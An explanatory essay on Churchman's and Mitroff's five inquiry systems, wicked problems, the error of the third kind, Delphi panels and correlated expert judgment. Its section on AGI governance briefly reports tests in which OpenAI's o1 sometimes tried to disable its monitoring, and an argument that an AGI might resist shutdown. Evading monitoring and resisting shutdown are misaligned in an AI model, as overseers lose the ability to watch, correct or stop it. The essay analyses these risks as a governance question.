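# Five Inquiry Systems for Knowledge under Uncertainty: Expert Consensus, Analytic Modelling, Multiple Perspectives, Dialectical Debate and Systems Thinking

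## What an inquiry system is and where the five come from

An inquiry system is a way of producing knowledge with its own reason for trusting the result. The organisational theorist Ian Mitroff and the systems scientist Harold Linstone sort these systems into five types: expert consensus, analytic modelling, multiple perspectives, dialectical debate and systems thinking. They took the scheme from the philosopher C. West Churchman, who based it on the theories of knowledge of John Locke, G. W. Leibniz, Immanuel Kant, G. W. F. Hegel and the American philosopher E. A. Singer. Most people who use it work in management, long-range forecasting and the design of information systems.

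The scheme addresses disputes in which two careful people study the same question and reach opposite answers because they differ over what would justify an answer. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), Mitroff and the computer scientist Murray Turoff gave the quarrel over the "World Model" as an example. Jay Forrester and Dennis Meadows had built this computer simulation of global growth, which became famous through the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, and they defended it by citing its richness and robustness. Many critics replied that a sound forecast has to start from accurate statistics. More structure in the model would not have satisfied those critics, and the modellers' defence did not depend on better statistics. Mitroff and Turoff thought that people often fall into disputes like this without knowing why, because their ideas of what counts as knowledge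 run so deep that they are often the last to notice them.

### Input, operator, output, guarantor

Mitroff and Linstone's *The Unbounded Mind* (1993) diagrams an inquiry system with four parts: inputs, an operator, outputs and a guarantor. Ing reproduces the diagram in *Inquiring systems and asking the right question*. The inquirer starts with inputs, and the operator turns them into outputs, which the inquirer then treats as true. The guarantor is whatever the inquirer relies on to justify accepting the output. Storesund and Mitroff (2023), in *Tools, Exercises, and Strategies for Coping With Complexity*, define the guarantor as a promise that if the inquirer starts with the right kind of inputs and operates on them in the right way, the output will be the truth.

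A formula from school physics shows the parts at work. A body that falls from rest, with no air resistance, covers in time $T$ the distance

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}GT^2,$$

where $G$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who derives this takes Newton's laws as input. The operator is calculus: a constant acceleration $G$ gives a speed of $GT$ after time $T$, and summing that speed over the fall gives $\tfrac{1}{2}GT^2$. The formula is the output, and the guarantor is the validity of the derivation. But a person could also get there by asking fifty observers to time falling stones and accepting whatever relation their readings agree on. The output would be the same formula. The inputs would now be readings, and the reason to believe the formula would be that the observers agree.

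In that second procedure, agreement both produces the result and serves as the only check on it. Storesund and Mitroff therefore argue that anyone who relies on expert consensus should ask how the experts came to agree, and in particular whether somebody forced them to.

The 1975 chapter lays out a longer chain. An event in the world supplies raw data. A filter puts the data into a form that a model can take, the model (an algorithm or just a set of rules of thumb) turns them into information, and a second filter turns the information into something a decision-maker can use, such as a policy recommendation. For Mitroff and Turoff, inquiry systems differ in which links they treat as fundamental and in how tightly they connect them. Expert consensus puts data before theory and keeps the two separate. Analytic modelling puts theory first. Multiple perspectives treats the two as inseparable,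 because nobody can collect data without some prior idea of what is worth observing. Mitroff and Turoff admit that a chain beginning with data that simply exist in the world already starts where Locke does, and that they see no way to describe inquiry without using some inquiry system.

The guarantor is the most philosophical part of an inquiry system. *Churchman's Inquiring Systems* (Linden, Kuhn and colleagues, 2007), a chapter-by-chapter summary of Churchman's main book, shows where he got the idea. Churchman considered Descartes' method of doubt as a way to guarantee that a sentence is true, but rejected it because he saw no way to implement it. He then turned to God as guarantor and to Spinoza, who ranked ways of knowing by whether the knower can explain why the knowledge holds. Hearsay ranks near the bottom. Churchman's modern example is a computer with an encyclopaedia in its memory,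 which can output any number of facts but contains nothing that guarantees they are accurate. The highest rank goes to a mind that knows something and also knows why it knows it.

None of the five systems reaches that standard. Mitroff and Turoff say that nobody can know anything with perfect certainty, including this claim. They also concede that there is no sure way to prove the assumptions behind any of the systems. A guarantor in their sense is therefore a reason that an inquirer has decided to accept, and it does not guarantee that the conclusion is true.

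### From William James to the plain names

The line begins with William James, the Harvard philosopher and psychologist who helped found pragmatism, the view that an idea's truth has to do with the difference it makes in practice. In 1896 James recommended a former student, Edgar Arthur Singer, to the University of Pennsylvania as the "best all around student" he had had in philosophy. Mitroff and Linstone tell this story in a passage that Ing quotes. Singer later taught Churchman, who taught Mitroff philosophy of science at Berkeley in the 1960s.

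Singer held that no science is basic, because every science at some point needs every other. In his view, physics cannot be the foundation for the other sciences, because people do physics, and people have a psychology and live in a society. Richard Mason, who worked with Mitroff for decades, describes Singer's way of comparing philosophies in a foreword to Linden and colleagues. He calls it a "dialectic of the schools", in which Singer looked for the few assumptions that divide the many theories of inquiry.

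Churchman (1962) turned this comparison into a design problem in *On Inquiring Systems*, a paper for the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica. He observed that scientists inherited their way of working from predecessors who had themselves only modified what they inherited, and he asked how one would design a system for creating knowledge if one could start from scratch. For Churchman, a thing is a system only if it serves a purpose that some designer intends and other systems could serve the same purpose. Calling science a system therefore implies that there are alternative designs, and the natural next step is to set them out.

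In *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971), Churchman defines inquiry as an activity that produces knowledge, and knowledge as a person's ability to do something correctly. This restates James's pragmatism in systems terms. By this definition, knowledge lies in the reader who can use a library, not in the library itself. Churchman then took one philosopher from each of five schools and rewrote each one's theory of knowledge as a design with inputs, processes and a guarantor.

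In *Singerian Inquiring Systems* (1970), the draft of his chapter on Singer, Churchman compared the philosophers to learn when and how an inquirer should revise its initial assumptions. Followers of Leibniz weigh competing bodies of theory against each other. Followers of Locke leave the matter to a community of reasonable people, which seems to work best when nobody spells out the grounds of the agreement. Kant thought there was only one way to shape experience, so he gave no guidance on changing it. Hegel advised building the opposite view whenever a strong agreement forms, though Churchman complained that Hegel never showed that this achieves anything. Singer's rule, taken from the science of measurement, was to measure more finely whenever all the readings agree, until they stop agreeing.

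Many readers know the five systems through Mitroff, probably in part because Churchman's book is difficult and had gone out of print by the time Linden and colleagues wrote their summary. Mitroff brought the systems into forecasting in a 1975 chapter with Turoff on Delphi, a method that collects anonymous expert judgments over several rounds and shows the experts the group's answers between rounds. Mitroff and Turoff used the five systems to work out what kind of knowledge a Delphi exercise yields and what other kinds a different design could yield. They also described Locke's system before Leibniz's, whereas Churchman had begun with Leibniz, and Mitroff kept the new order in his later books.

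Mitroff and Linstone removed the philosophers' names from the chapter titles and called the systems Agreement, The World as a Formula, Multiple Realities, Conflict and Unbounded Systems Thinking. The table of contents puts the first two under "Old Thinking", the next two under "Complex Thinking" and the last under "New Thinking", so readers see the systems ranked before they read about them. Mitroff gradually adopted plainer labels in later books. Storesund and Mitroff write of expert consensus, analytic modelling, multiple perspectives, dialectical inquiry and systems thinking, although in the same chapter they also use "Expert Agreement", "The One True Formula" and "Expert Disagreement" for three of them.

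The classification and nearly all of this history come from people who belong to this intellectual line themselves. Mitroff and Turoff wrote that systems thinking is a theory about the other four systems. They acknowledged that their own descriptions of those four were an exercise in systems thinking, and that a different theory of inquiry would have described them differently. A follower of Leibniz would presumably classify the systems another way and place analytic modelling near the top.

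### The five side by side

The questions in the last column condense the ones that Mitroff and Turoff give for each system.

| Inquiry system | Philosopher | What counts as input | Guarantor | Question to put to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Locke | Observations or expert judgments, prior to any theory | Agreement among qualified observers or judges | Leaving formal models aside, what data or expert agreement support it, and how probable is it? |
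| Analytic modelling | Leibniz | Axioms and other elementary formal truths | Proof and internal consistency | Leaving data and personal opinion aside, can one derive it from a rational model? |
| Multiple perspectives | Kant | At least two models, each with the data that it calls for | Fit between each model and its data, plus the insight gained from seeing several views | Which combination of data and theory supports it, and what are the alternatives? |
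| Dialectical debate | Hegel | Two opposed views and one shared set of data | Conflict intense enough to expose the assumptions on both sides | Does a sharply different world-view support the opposite claim, and can a third view come out of the clash? |
| Systems thinking | Singer | The other four systems, with knowledge from any field, ethics included | The breadth of what the inquirer has brought in | Is the perspective broad enough, and was this the right question from the start? |

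The guarantors of dialectical debate and systems thinking are less settled than the table suggests. Courtney, Croasdell and Paradice (1998), in *Inquiring Organizations*, worked directly from Churchman's book. For dialectical debate they name an objective observer, a "bigger" mind that watches the two sides and forms the synthesis. Mitroff and Turoff trust the conflict itself and leave the synthesis to whichever decision-maker is watching. The difference matters to anyone running such a debate, because Churchman's version needs a judge who understands more than either side. For systems thinking, Courtney and colleagues name replicability and another Hegelian observer of this kind. Mitroff and Turoff state guarantors only for the other four systems, and the table's entry for systems thinking follows Storesund and Mitroff's later account of what makes an answer objective.

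People are often told to be objective, but Storesund and Mitroff point out that each inquiry system gives the word its own meaning. Under expert consensus, an objective answer rests on hard data and tight agreement among observers. Under analytic modelling, it follows logically from self-evident premises. Under dialectical debate, it has survived the most intense argument between the most disparate views. Two people can therefore accuse each other of lacking objectivity and both be right by their own standards. Storesund and Mitroff take a systems thinker's view and propose that being objective means choosing the mode of inquiry that suits one's purpose, after a debate about all of them.

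Mason, in the foreword to Linden and colleagues, derives the first four systems from two yes-or-no questions: whether prior theory leads the inquiry, and whether observed fact leads it. Theory alone gives Leibniz and fact alone gives Locke. If neither leads, argument has to drive the inquiry, which gives Hegel. If both lead, the result is Kant. Mason's wording for this last case is contradictory if read literally, since theory predominates over fact and fact over theory, so he explains it as equal footing. Singer does not fit into this two-by-two grid. Mason adds him as a fifth option because Churchman found that the other four could not cope with whole systems. The grid makes the scheme easier to remember but does not prove that there are five kinds of inquiry, and Mitroff and Turoff say that their list is not exhaustive.

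The philosophers' names are labels for types, and whether they fit what Locke or Hegel wrote is a separate dispute. Mitroff and Turoff call the types "pure modes" from which people can construct others, and most real work is a mixture. In their view, statistics uses analytic modelling in its theorems and expert consensus in its attitude to raw data, which statisticians tend to treat as existing before any theory. *Churchman's Inquirers as Design Templates For Knowledge Management Systems* applies the types to software. It classes a program that redacts confidential documents as Leibnizian, because the program tests each suspicious pattern against a fixed set of rules, and the hurricane models at the US National Hurricane Center as Kantian, because they fit incoming data to models.

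### The perfect apple pie

Mitroff's teaching example came from a student, who explained the five systems in a letter to her mother about how to bake the perfect apple pie. Expert consensus means surveying as many expert bakers around the world as possible and declaring the recipe with the most votes perfect. The student worried that the blandest recipe would win. Analytic modelling means choosing one science, such as chemistry, and working out the ingredients and their order from its laws. She could not see why the science should be chemistry rather than psychology, given how much the baker's state of mind matters. With multiple perspectives, several schools of baking each frame the task differently and arrive at their own pie, and someone compares the pies before choosing one. Dialectical debate sets the two schools that disagree most against each other, much as in the television contest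 *Iron Chef*, in the hope of producing a recipe nobody had proposed. Systems thinking widens the task to include the look of the kitchen, the ethics of the ingredients and the attitudes of the cook and staff.

Storesund and Mitroff tell a longer version in which a maker of fruit bars holds a worldwide contest for the perfect dish. Thousands of recipes arrive, and the judges realise that they never decided what "perfect" means. One judge proposes using a computer to average all the entries and naming the result the winner, so that nobody has to define the word. The others object, and the committee cannot agree to choose the winner by agreement. Somebody then suggests sorting the entries by region or school of cooking and picking a winner from each group, and everyone accepts. Storesund and Mitroff note that the committee has used expert consensus to select the multiple perspectives approach.

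Both stories are biased against votes and formulas, which look foolish on any task where, as here, nobody has said what would make a dish perfect or what else would count as success. If the contest had asked for the cheapest recipe under a fixed number of calories, a short calculation would have identified the winner, so a debate between two schools of cooking would have wasted time.

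## Well-defined problems and wicked problems

Finding the cheapest recipe under a fixed number of calories is a well-defined problem. Everyone agrees on what the task is, and anyone can recognise a solution. The design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber called such problems "tame" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Their examples include solving an equation and forcing checkmate in five moves. Mitroff and Turoff prefer the term "well-structured". Such problems can still be hard. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can be beyond every existing computer, even though a proposed pair can be checked with a single multiplication.

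Rittel and Webber thought that questions of public policy, such as what a city should do about street crime or where a motorway should go, are not well-defined problems. They called them "wicked problems", meaning that they resist solution, not that anyone involved is evil. They listed ten properties that distinguish such problems.

### The ten properties

The properties overlap. For example, Doker (2025) observes in *The Wicked Nature of AGI* that a wicked problem has no test partly because it has no definitive statement and no point at which it is finished. The list is easier to follow when sorted by the step of inquiry that each property blocks.

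Three of the properties leave the inquirer without an agreed statement of the problem. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, it is a symptom of some other problem, and people can explain it in several ways that lead to different remedies. Someone who blames street crime on a shortage of police will hire officers, while someone who blames it on a shortage of jobs will pay for training and may go on to ask what caused the unemployment. Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can understand such a problem before working on a solution, because deciding what information to collect requires some idea of the solution.

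Work on a wicked problem also has no natural end like checkmate in chess, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They can never show that their chosen solution is the best available, because there is no complete list of possible solutions.

People judge a solution to a wicked problem as good or bad, or more often as "good enough", and their judgments depend on their interests and values. No test can settle whether the solution is good, either immediately or later, because its consequences keep spreading for years and late harms may outweigh early benefits.

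The remaining three properties rule out trial and error. Every attempt counts, because a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works out and then restore the old neighbourhood. Every wicked problem is also essentially unique. Rittel and Webber accepted that two problems may have much in common, but thought that some further difference might always outweigh the similarities, which makes it risky to borrow a solution from elsewhere. Finally, the planner has "no right to be wrong". Nobody blames scientists for proposing a hypothesis that later fails, but a planner's mistakes affect other people.

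These obstacles affect some inquiry systems more than others. The lack of a problem statement hinders analytic modelling most, because a modeller needs one to begin. Expert consensus can begin without one, but without a way to test answers, experts cannot build the track record that would show which of them deserve trust.

### Taming, messes and wicked messes

The term "wicked problems" appeared in print before Rittel and Webber's paper. In *Wicked Problems*, a guest editorial for the journal *Management Science*, Churchman (1967) reported that Rittel had used it in a recent seminar to describe social problems with confusing information and many decision-makers whose values conflict. Rittel had also described two ways people try to "tame" these problems. One is to create an aura of good feeling or consensus. The other, typical of operations research (the use of mathematical models to improve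 management decisions), is to carve off a piece of the problem, solve that piece and leave the rest to a manager. The two correspond closely to expert consensus and analytic modelling, the first two systems in Mitroff's later list.

Churchman thought that carving off a piece of a wicked problem tames only its "growl", so that it "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". He proposed as a moral principle that anyone who tries to tame part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, is morally wrong. He expected management scientists to find this ridiculous, since their teachers had told them to work only on feasible problems. They could reply that they are honest with the manager about what they have left out, but Churchman found this answer weak because a large computer program and expensive months of data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control, despite any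 caveats. He ended by asking, without claiming to know, how far analysts must go in making managers understand what remains unsolved.

Russell Ackoff, a founder and past president of the Operations Research Society of America, criticised the profession for a related reason. In a 1979 address that Mitroff quotes in HuffPost, Ackoff said that managers face "messes", which are systems of changing problems that interact, and never separate problems. Analysts abstract individual problems out of a mess, but combining the best solution to each does not give the best solution to the mess. He had already told a 1972 meeting of operations researchers and engineers how "messes were murdered by reducing them to problems", as quoted in an obituary tribute by INFORMS (2009).

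A small example shows why the parts do not add up. Suppose that a purchasing manager chooses the size of deliveries, $x$, and a warehouse manager chooses how much floor space to rent, $y$. The company's total cost is

$$C(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x,y),$$

where $f$ is the cost of buying, $g$ is the rent and $h$ is the cost of goods that do not fit in the building. The purchasing manager minimises $f$ by ordering in bulk, and the warehouse manager minimises $g$ by renting the smallest building available. Each has solved the problem correctly, and the company is left with lorryloads of stock in the car park. If $h$ were zero, the two separate solutions would also be the best joint solution.

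But an analyst who knows all three functions can minimise $C$ directly. The mess is then a larger well-defined problem, so interdependence alone does not make a problem wicked. *How to deliver successful projects with increasing socioeconomic and political complexity?* (2004), a conference paper for project managers, separates the two properties in a matrix of tame problems, wicked problems, messes and "wicked messes", which are both wicked and messes.

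Mitroff calls much of modern public life, including the Covid-19 pandemic, a "wicked mess". In HuffPost he links about twenty messes in a chain, from sustainability through climate change, terrorism, poverty, racism and health care to capitalism and back to sustainability. He holds that nobody can cope with any of them without coping with all of them together. This goes too far, because health workers had eradicated smallpox by 1980 while poverty, corruption and war continued. That campaign dealt with one part of a much larger mess, and it is hard to see what was morally wrong with it.

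### The error of the third kind

Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. Some also proposed a third kind, which A. W. Kimball described in 1957 as giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, took up the idea and defined the error as the probability of having solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. In later management writing, the term usually means the mistake of solving the wrong problem precisely, rather than its probability.

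The standard illustration is a story about slow lifts, which Benjamin (2020), in *Ackoff's lift and Rory Sutherland's fantasy…*, traces to Ackoff's book *Re-creating the Corporation* (1999). Tenants of an office building complain about the wait, and the owner calls in engineers. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that each lift takes $R$ seconds for a round trip and that $n$ lifts leave the ground floor at even intervals. A lift then leaves every $R/n$ seconds, and someone who turns up at a random moment waits on average half as long:

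$$W = \frac{R}{2n}.$$

With two lifts and a round trip of 180 seconds, the average wait is 45 seconds. A third lift would cut it to 30 seconds. The arithmetic is correct, and the owner might pay for a new shaft through every floor based on this. In the story, somebody suggests instead that people complain because they are bored, and the owner puts up mirrors beside the lifts. The complaints stop, although the average wait is still 45 seconds.

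The engineers had worked out how to shorten the wait, but the owner needed to know why people minded it, which no one could have learned from the formula. The mirrors could also have been a mistake. If tenants had been arriving late for meetings upstairs, the owner would have needed the third lift, and the mirrors, though very cheap, would have solved the wrong problem.

Specialist training makes people more likely to solve the wrong problem. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes how consultants from different specialties see different problems in the same organisation. An industrial engineer, for instance, tends to find an inefficient flow of materials. *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification* adds that sophisticated problem-solving tools often hide this error. HR Exchange Network's *Don't Solve the Wrong Problems Precisely!* is wrong to trace all serious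 management errors to this one, since managers also fail at problems they have identified correctly.

The error of the third kind, solving the wrong problem, is hard to apply to wicked problems. Mitroff and Featheringham's definition assumes that there is a right problem to solve, while Rittel and Webber say that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. A weaker version of the concept still applies, because even when no statement of a problem is the right one, some statements leave out what the people affected care about, and an inquirer can find that out by asking them.

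### Matching the method to the problem

If problems differ this much, it seems natural to choose a method based on the type of problem. Mitroff and Turoff do this in their chapter in Linstone and Turoff's book, where they describe which problems each inquiry system suits.

Expert consensus and analytic modelling suit well-structured problems. Consensus requires strong agreement on what the problem is. Modelling requires a situation simple enough to model, an analytic solution and good reasons to believe the model will keep applying. Multiple perspectives suits ill-structured problems, which allow neither a clear consensus nor a simple calculation. Dialectical debate is for "wickedly" ill-structured problems, where people argue intensely about what the problem really is. Systems thinking manages the use of the other four, so it has no class of problem of its own.

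On a clear-cut problem, by contrast, Mitroff and Turoff expect several rival models to waste time and money and conflict to be a nuisance. Systems thinking gives the broadest view of any problem, but its cost may be prohibitive. Mitroff and Turoff also apply the rule to Delphi. An exercise that aims at consensus may suit technological forecasting, but it suits strategic planning or policy formulation less well, because those tasks call for new alternatives. Stergiou and Johnson, in *Why We Need to Distinguish Problem Solving Types in Information Systems Design*, also separate well-structured, ill-structured and wicked problems and give each type its own solution method.

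The rule has a difficulty when applied to debate. Mitroff and Turoff recognise a wickedly ill-structured problem by the intense disagreement it produces, but they also value debate because it exposes assumptions that experts overlook when they agree. A question on which experts agree too easily would look well-structured, so under the rule it would go to expert consensus, the method least likely to uncover a shared mistake. Mitroff and Turoff partly allow for this by saying that if relying on expert judgment seems too risky, the decision-maker may need another system however strong the agreement is. The choice then depends on the stakes as well as the type of problem.

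The rule is based on reasoning rather than an empirical finding. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* notes that earlier field studies had found mostly favourable reactions to structured debate but had not shown that it produced better plans.

### Degrees of wickedness

The rule also assumes that people can sort problems into types, and critics of the word "wicked" doubt that the line is sharp. John Alford and Brian Head, in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017), argue that wickedness is a matter of degree, and they look separately at how intractable the problem is and how divided the people involved are. Rittel himself seems to have applied the word to nearly every problem, which would make it no help in choosing a method. Churchman left the seminar with the impression that the only problems that are not wicked belong to "nursery school, academia and the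 like".

*Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* (Levine, 2026) gives another reason to expect wickedness to come in degrees. Levine traces it to three sources: people lack knowledge, they have to make moral choices, and somebody needs the legitimate authority to decide. A problem can have one without the others. Levine asks whether a large language model could supply the missing knowledge by modelling a large part of society. Even if it could, the moral choices and the need for legitimate authority would remain, and Levine worries that people would accept the model's answers anyway because they are quick and inexpensive.

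Critics also complain that the label can excuse giving up. For example, an official could blame every failed homelessness programme on the problem being wicked. The ten properties do not justify giving up, since a solution that nobody can prove best may still be much better than doing nothing. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* presents systematic procedures for both structuring and solving ill-defined and wicked problems.

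### Wicked and hard to test

Some questions are difficult because a decision depends on the answer before anyone can check it against outcomes, but such questions need not be wicked. For example, engineers cannot wait to see whether a particular copper canister, buried in a particular rock, will hold nuclear waste for 100,000 years. Yet everyone can agree on what the question means, and it has a true answer that does not depend on anyone's values.

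A question can also be wicked without being hard to test. A city deciding how to divide its road space between cars, buses and bicycles can put up temporary barriers for six months and measure journey times, injuries and shop takings. The council can then check everyone's forecasts before committing to a permanent scheme. Residents may accept every figure and still disagree about whether the scheme worked, because some wanted safer streets and others wanted parking spaces. The problem lacks one of Rittel and Webber's properties of wicked problems, because the council can remove the barriers, but it still has no agreed statement and no shared standard of success.

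The distinction affects the choice of method. People who disagree about the road scheme need to discuss what they want from the street, and more data cannot replace that discussion. For the canister, the useful work is in corrosion models and evidence from old buried metal, and a debate about values would be irrelevant. Many large decisions involve both difficulties. Mitroff and Turoff describe a company whose executives had split into two camps over its future. The camps disagreed about the nature of the organisation, and their plans rested on assumptions that nobody could verify before the company had to choose.

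### Is artificial general intelligence a wicked problem?

Doker, of the European University Institute, applies the ten properties to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. Doker concludes that AGI has all ten and is "the epitome of a wicked problem". Doker argues that regulation such as the European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as products with predictable purposes and ignores AGI, and wants lawmakers to replace fixed rules with ones they keep revising.

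AGI is a technology, not a problem, so the claim that it is a wicked problem has to be about how societies should govern it. That governance problem fully meets eight of the ten properties of wicked problems and partly meets the other two.

| Property | Doker's main argument | Does governing AGI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Experts define AGI differently, and see it as an engineering or an ethical problem | Yes, because of the second point |
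| No stopping rule | AGI may keep developing and set its own goals | Yes, but for another reason |
| Good or bad, not true or false | People disagree about whose values an AGI should follow | Yes, for choices of policy |
| No immediate or ultimate test | Early gains, for example in health care, may hide later harm | Yes |
| One-shot solutions | Bad laws, and an AGI's own decisions, may be irreversible | In part |
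| No complete list of solutions | Governments regulate AI in many different ways | Yes, as with most new technologies |
| Essentially unique | People have never met an intelligence equal to their own | Yes, if AGI is as Doker describes |
| Symptom of another problem | Commercial motives and human prejudice shape AI | In part |
| Several explanations | AGI could be a technical, economic, political or existential issue | Yes |
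| No right to be wrong | Mistakes would affect everyone, including later generations | Yes |

The most convincing argument is Rittel and Webber's point that each way of explaining a problem leads to its own remedy. Someone who thinks AGI is mainly a technical problem will fund research on controlling it, someone who worries about jobs will look to economic policy, and someone who fears for human survival may want to ban it.

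Rittel and Webber said that wicked problems have no stopping rule, meaning that the people working on them cannot tell when they have finished. Doker writes instead about whether AGI will stop developing and whether anyone could switch it off, and cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to disable its monitoring. Those tests are relevant to controlling AGI, but not to whether the work of governing it is ever finished. That work does lack a stopping rule, because no law or safeguard would settle the matter for good.

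Some of the other arguments would apply to almost anything. To argue that AGI has no definite list of solutions, Doker cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who holds that all new technologies pose wicked problems. If he is right, this property does not set AGI apart. Most products also have commercial motives behind them, so calling AGI a symptom of those motives tells us little about AGI.

Of the ten properties, the one-shot property is the most important here and the least certain. Doker's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and soon shut down after users taught it to post racist messages. The case shows that a company can correct a mistake, but Doker argues that an AGI might resist a shutdown, which would make the same mistake permanent. Whether a given system would let its operators switch it off is a hard-to-test question rather than a wicked one, because people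 can agree on what it means but cannot safely check the answer on a system that is able to refuse.

Doker's own proposal depends on that answer. Lawmakers who keep revising their rules can learn from earlier attempts only if those attempts leave them able to try again. If an uncontrollable AGI would allow no second attempt, adaptive regulation would have to succeed before anyone built one.

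## Expert consensus

In expert consensus, the inquirer starts from observations or judgments and accepts a claim once the people qualified to judge it agree. Mitroff and Turoff describe observers agreeing on many small findings, which the inquirer combines into more general claims that also need agreement. Fifty people timing falling stones and fifty people estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction are both using this method. But unlike the first group, the second is judging an event that nobody has observed. They can only offer opinions, and anyone who accepts their answer has little evidence for it besides their agreement.

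Decision-makers often have to use opinions anyway, because they have nothing better, and researchers have spent decades looking for good ways to collect them.

### Delphi, round by round

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. They ran the first study in 1951 but published it only in 1963, because the subject was secret. Seven specialists, four of them economists, imagined themselves as Soviet planners choosing industrial targets in the United States and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart, without discussing the question with each other. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on data that panellists had asked for and considerations that others had raised. The estimates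 ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at the start and from 167 to 360 by the end.

Later organisers mostly gave panellists numbers as feedback. Suppose a panel has to forecast when half of all new lorries will be electric. In the first round the panellists list what the answer depends on, and in the second each names a year. The organisers then send everyone the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, say 2034 to 2042. An engineer who answered 2060 can change her answer to a year in that range or explain why she won't, perhaps because she doubts that anyone can build the charging stations in time. In the last round everyone reads her reason, without her name, and answers again. The organisers report the final median as the panel's forecast.

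Linstone and Turoff avoid a strict definition of Delphi, which they call more of an art than a science. They do expect some anonymity, which matters because a junior analyst may not contradict a general face to face. In 1975 they already described a version in which a computer compiled answers as they arrived, so nobody had to wait for the next questionnaire. Other variants seek alternatives rather than agreement.

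### Convergence is not accuracy

In the 1951 study, the largest estimate of the number of bombs needed was at first a hundred times the smallest, and at the end about twice the smallest. This shows only that the specialists moved closer together, not that their estimates became more accurate, because nobody has ever found out the true number. They may have converged because they learned something, or because they did not want to be the odd one out. In the lorry example, the procedure itself pushes estimates towards the median, since the engineer has to defend her answer and the people near the median do not.

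Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant showed in 1971 how strong this push towards the group's opinion can be. They ran a Delphi on the goals of a school of education in Virginia, and the panel gave one goal a below-average rating. Cyphert and Gant falsely told the panellists that the group had rated it highly, and in the next round the panellists rated it well above average.

The best-known attack on Delphi, Harold Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), came from inside RAND. Sackman compared the method with psychologists' professional standards for tests and questionnaires, and concluded that it failed them. Organisers seldom explained how they had chosen their experts. They wrote vague questions and did not check whether another panel would give the same answers. Sackman thought that anonymity encouraged careless replies, because nobody had to answer for them, and that pressure to conform made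 the consensus specious. He recommended that people stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be scientifically sound.

Joseph Coates, who worked on technology assessment, replied that Sackman was wrong to hold Delphi to the standards for psychological tests, because its purpose was to draw out considered judgment on questions that no one could answer with data or a model. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but objected that Sackman had blamed the method for the way people used it. Linstone closed the 1975 book with a list of pitfalls that includes "illusory expertise", "sloppy execution" and "overselling", so the two sides agreed on much.

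If Coates is right that the purpose of a Delphi is to bring out considerations, then the agreement at the end is a by-product, and nobody should cite the final median as evidence that the number is right. Experiments do provide some evidence that the method improves accuracy. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi panels were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two. However, many of these experiments used students and questions with known answers, while Delphi's main customers want forecasts that nobody can check for decades.

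### A hundred judges who count as three

Averaging many opinions improves accuracy only to the extent that people make different mistakes. Suppose that $n$ judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and is zero on average, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The error of the judges' average then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

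For $m$ fully independent judges the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as the real panel:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 100 judges and $r = 0.3$, the effective number of judges is $100/30.7$, or about 3.3. Recruiting more people hardly helps. With 2,778 judges the effective number is still about 3.3, because it cannot exceed $1/r$, a limit that Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler examined in 1985.

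Each judge's error has two parts. One part is particular to that judge, such as a slip in arithmetic or an odd personal experience, and these errors cancel out in a large group. The other part comes from something all the judges share, such as a textbook or a favourite analogy, and adding more judges does not remove it.

Correlation also makes a panel look more reliable than it is. An outsider sees the variance among the judges' answers, which has an expected value of $\sigma^2(1-r)$. If $r$ rises from 0 to 0.8, this variance falls by 80 per cent, while the effective size of a panel of 100 falls from 100 to about 1.2. Someone who takes agreement as the guarantor would therefore trust the panel more as $r$ rises, even though its answers contain less information.

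Delphi feedback can make panellists' errors smaller, when one of them shares a fact the others lacked, or more alike, when they all move towards the median. The range of answers shrinks in both cases, so a narrower range doesn't show which has happened. Because $r$ is a correlation between errors, nobody can measure it without knowing the right answer. When a question is hard to test, one can only look for reasons to expect shared mistakes.

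### What AI researchers say about extinction

The largest survey of this kind is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. AI Impacts emailed 20,066 addresses in the autumn of 2023, of which 18,459 worked, and about 15 per cent of the people it reached replied. A journal published the final version in 2025.

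Respondents answered once and never saw each other's reasons, so this was a poll rather than a Delphi. Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents one of three versions of the question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the respondent had to put a probability on | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
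| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The widely quoted figure of 5 per cent is the median in the top row. The figures in the middle row are higher than those in the top row, but they should not be, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions of the question, but they were assigned at random, so the more specific wording probably made the danger easier to picture.

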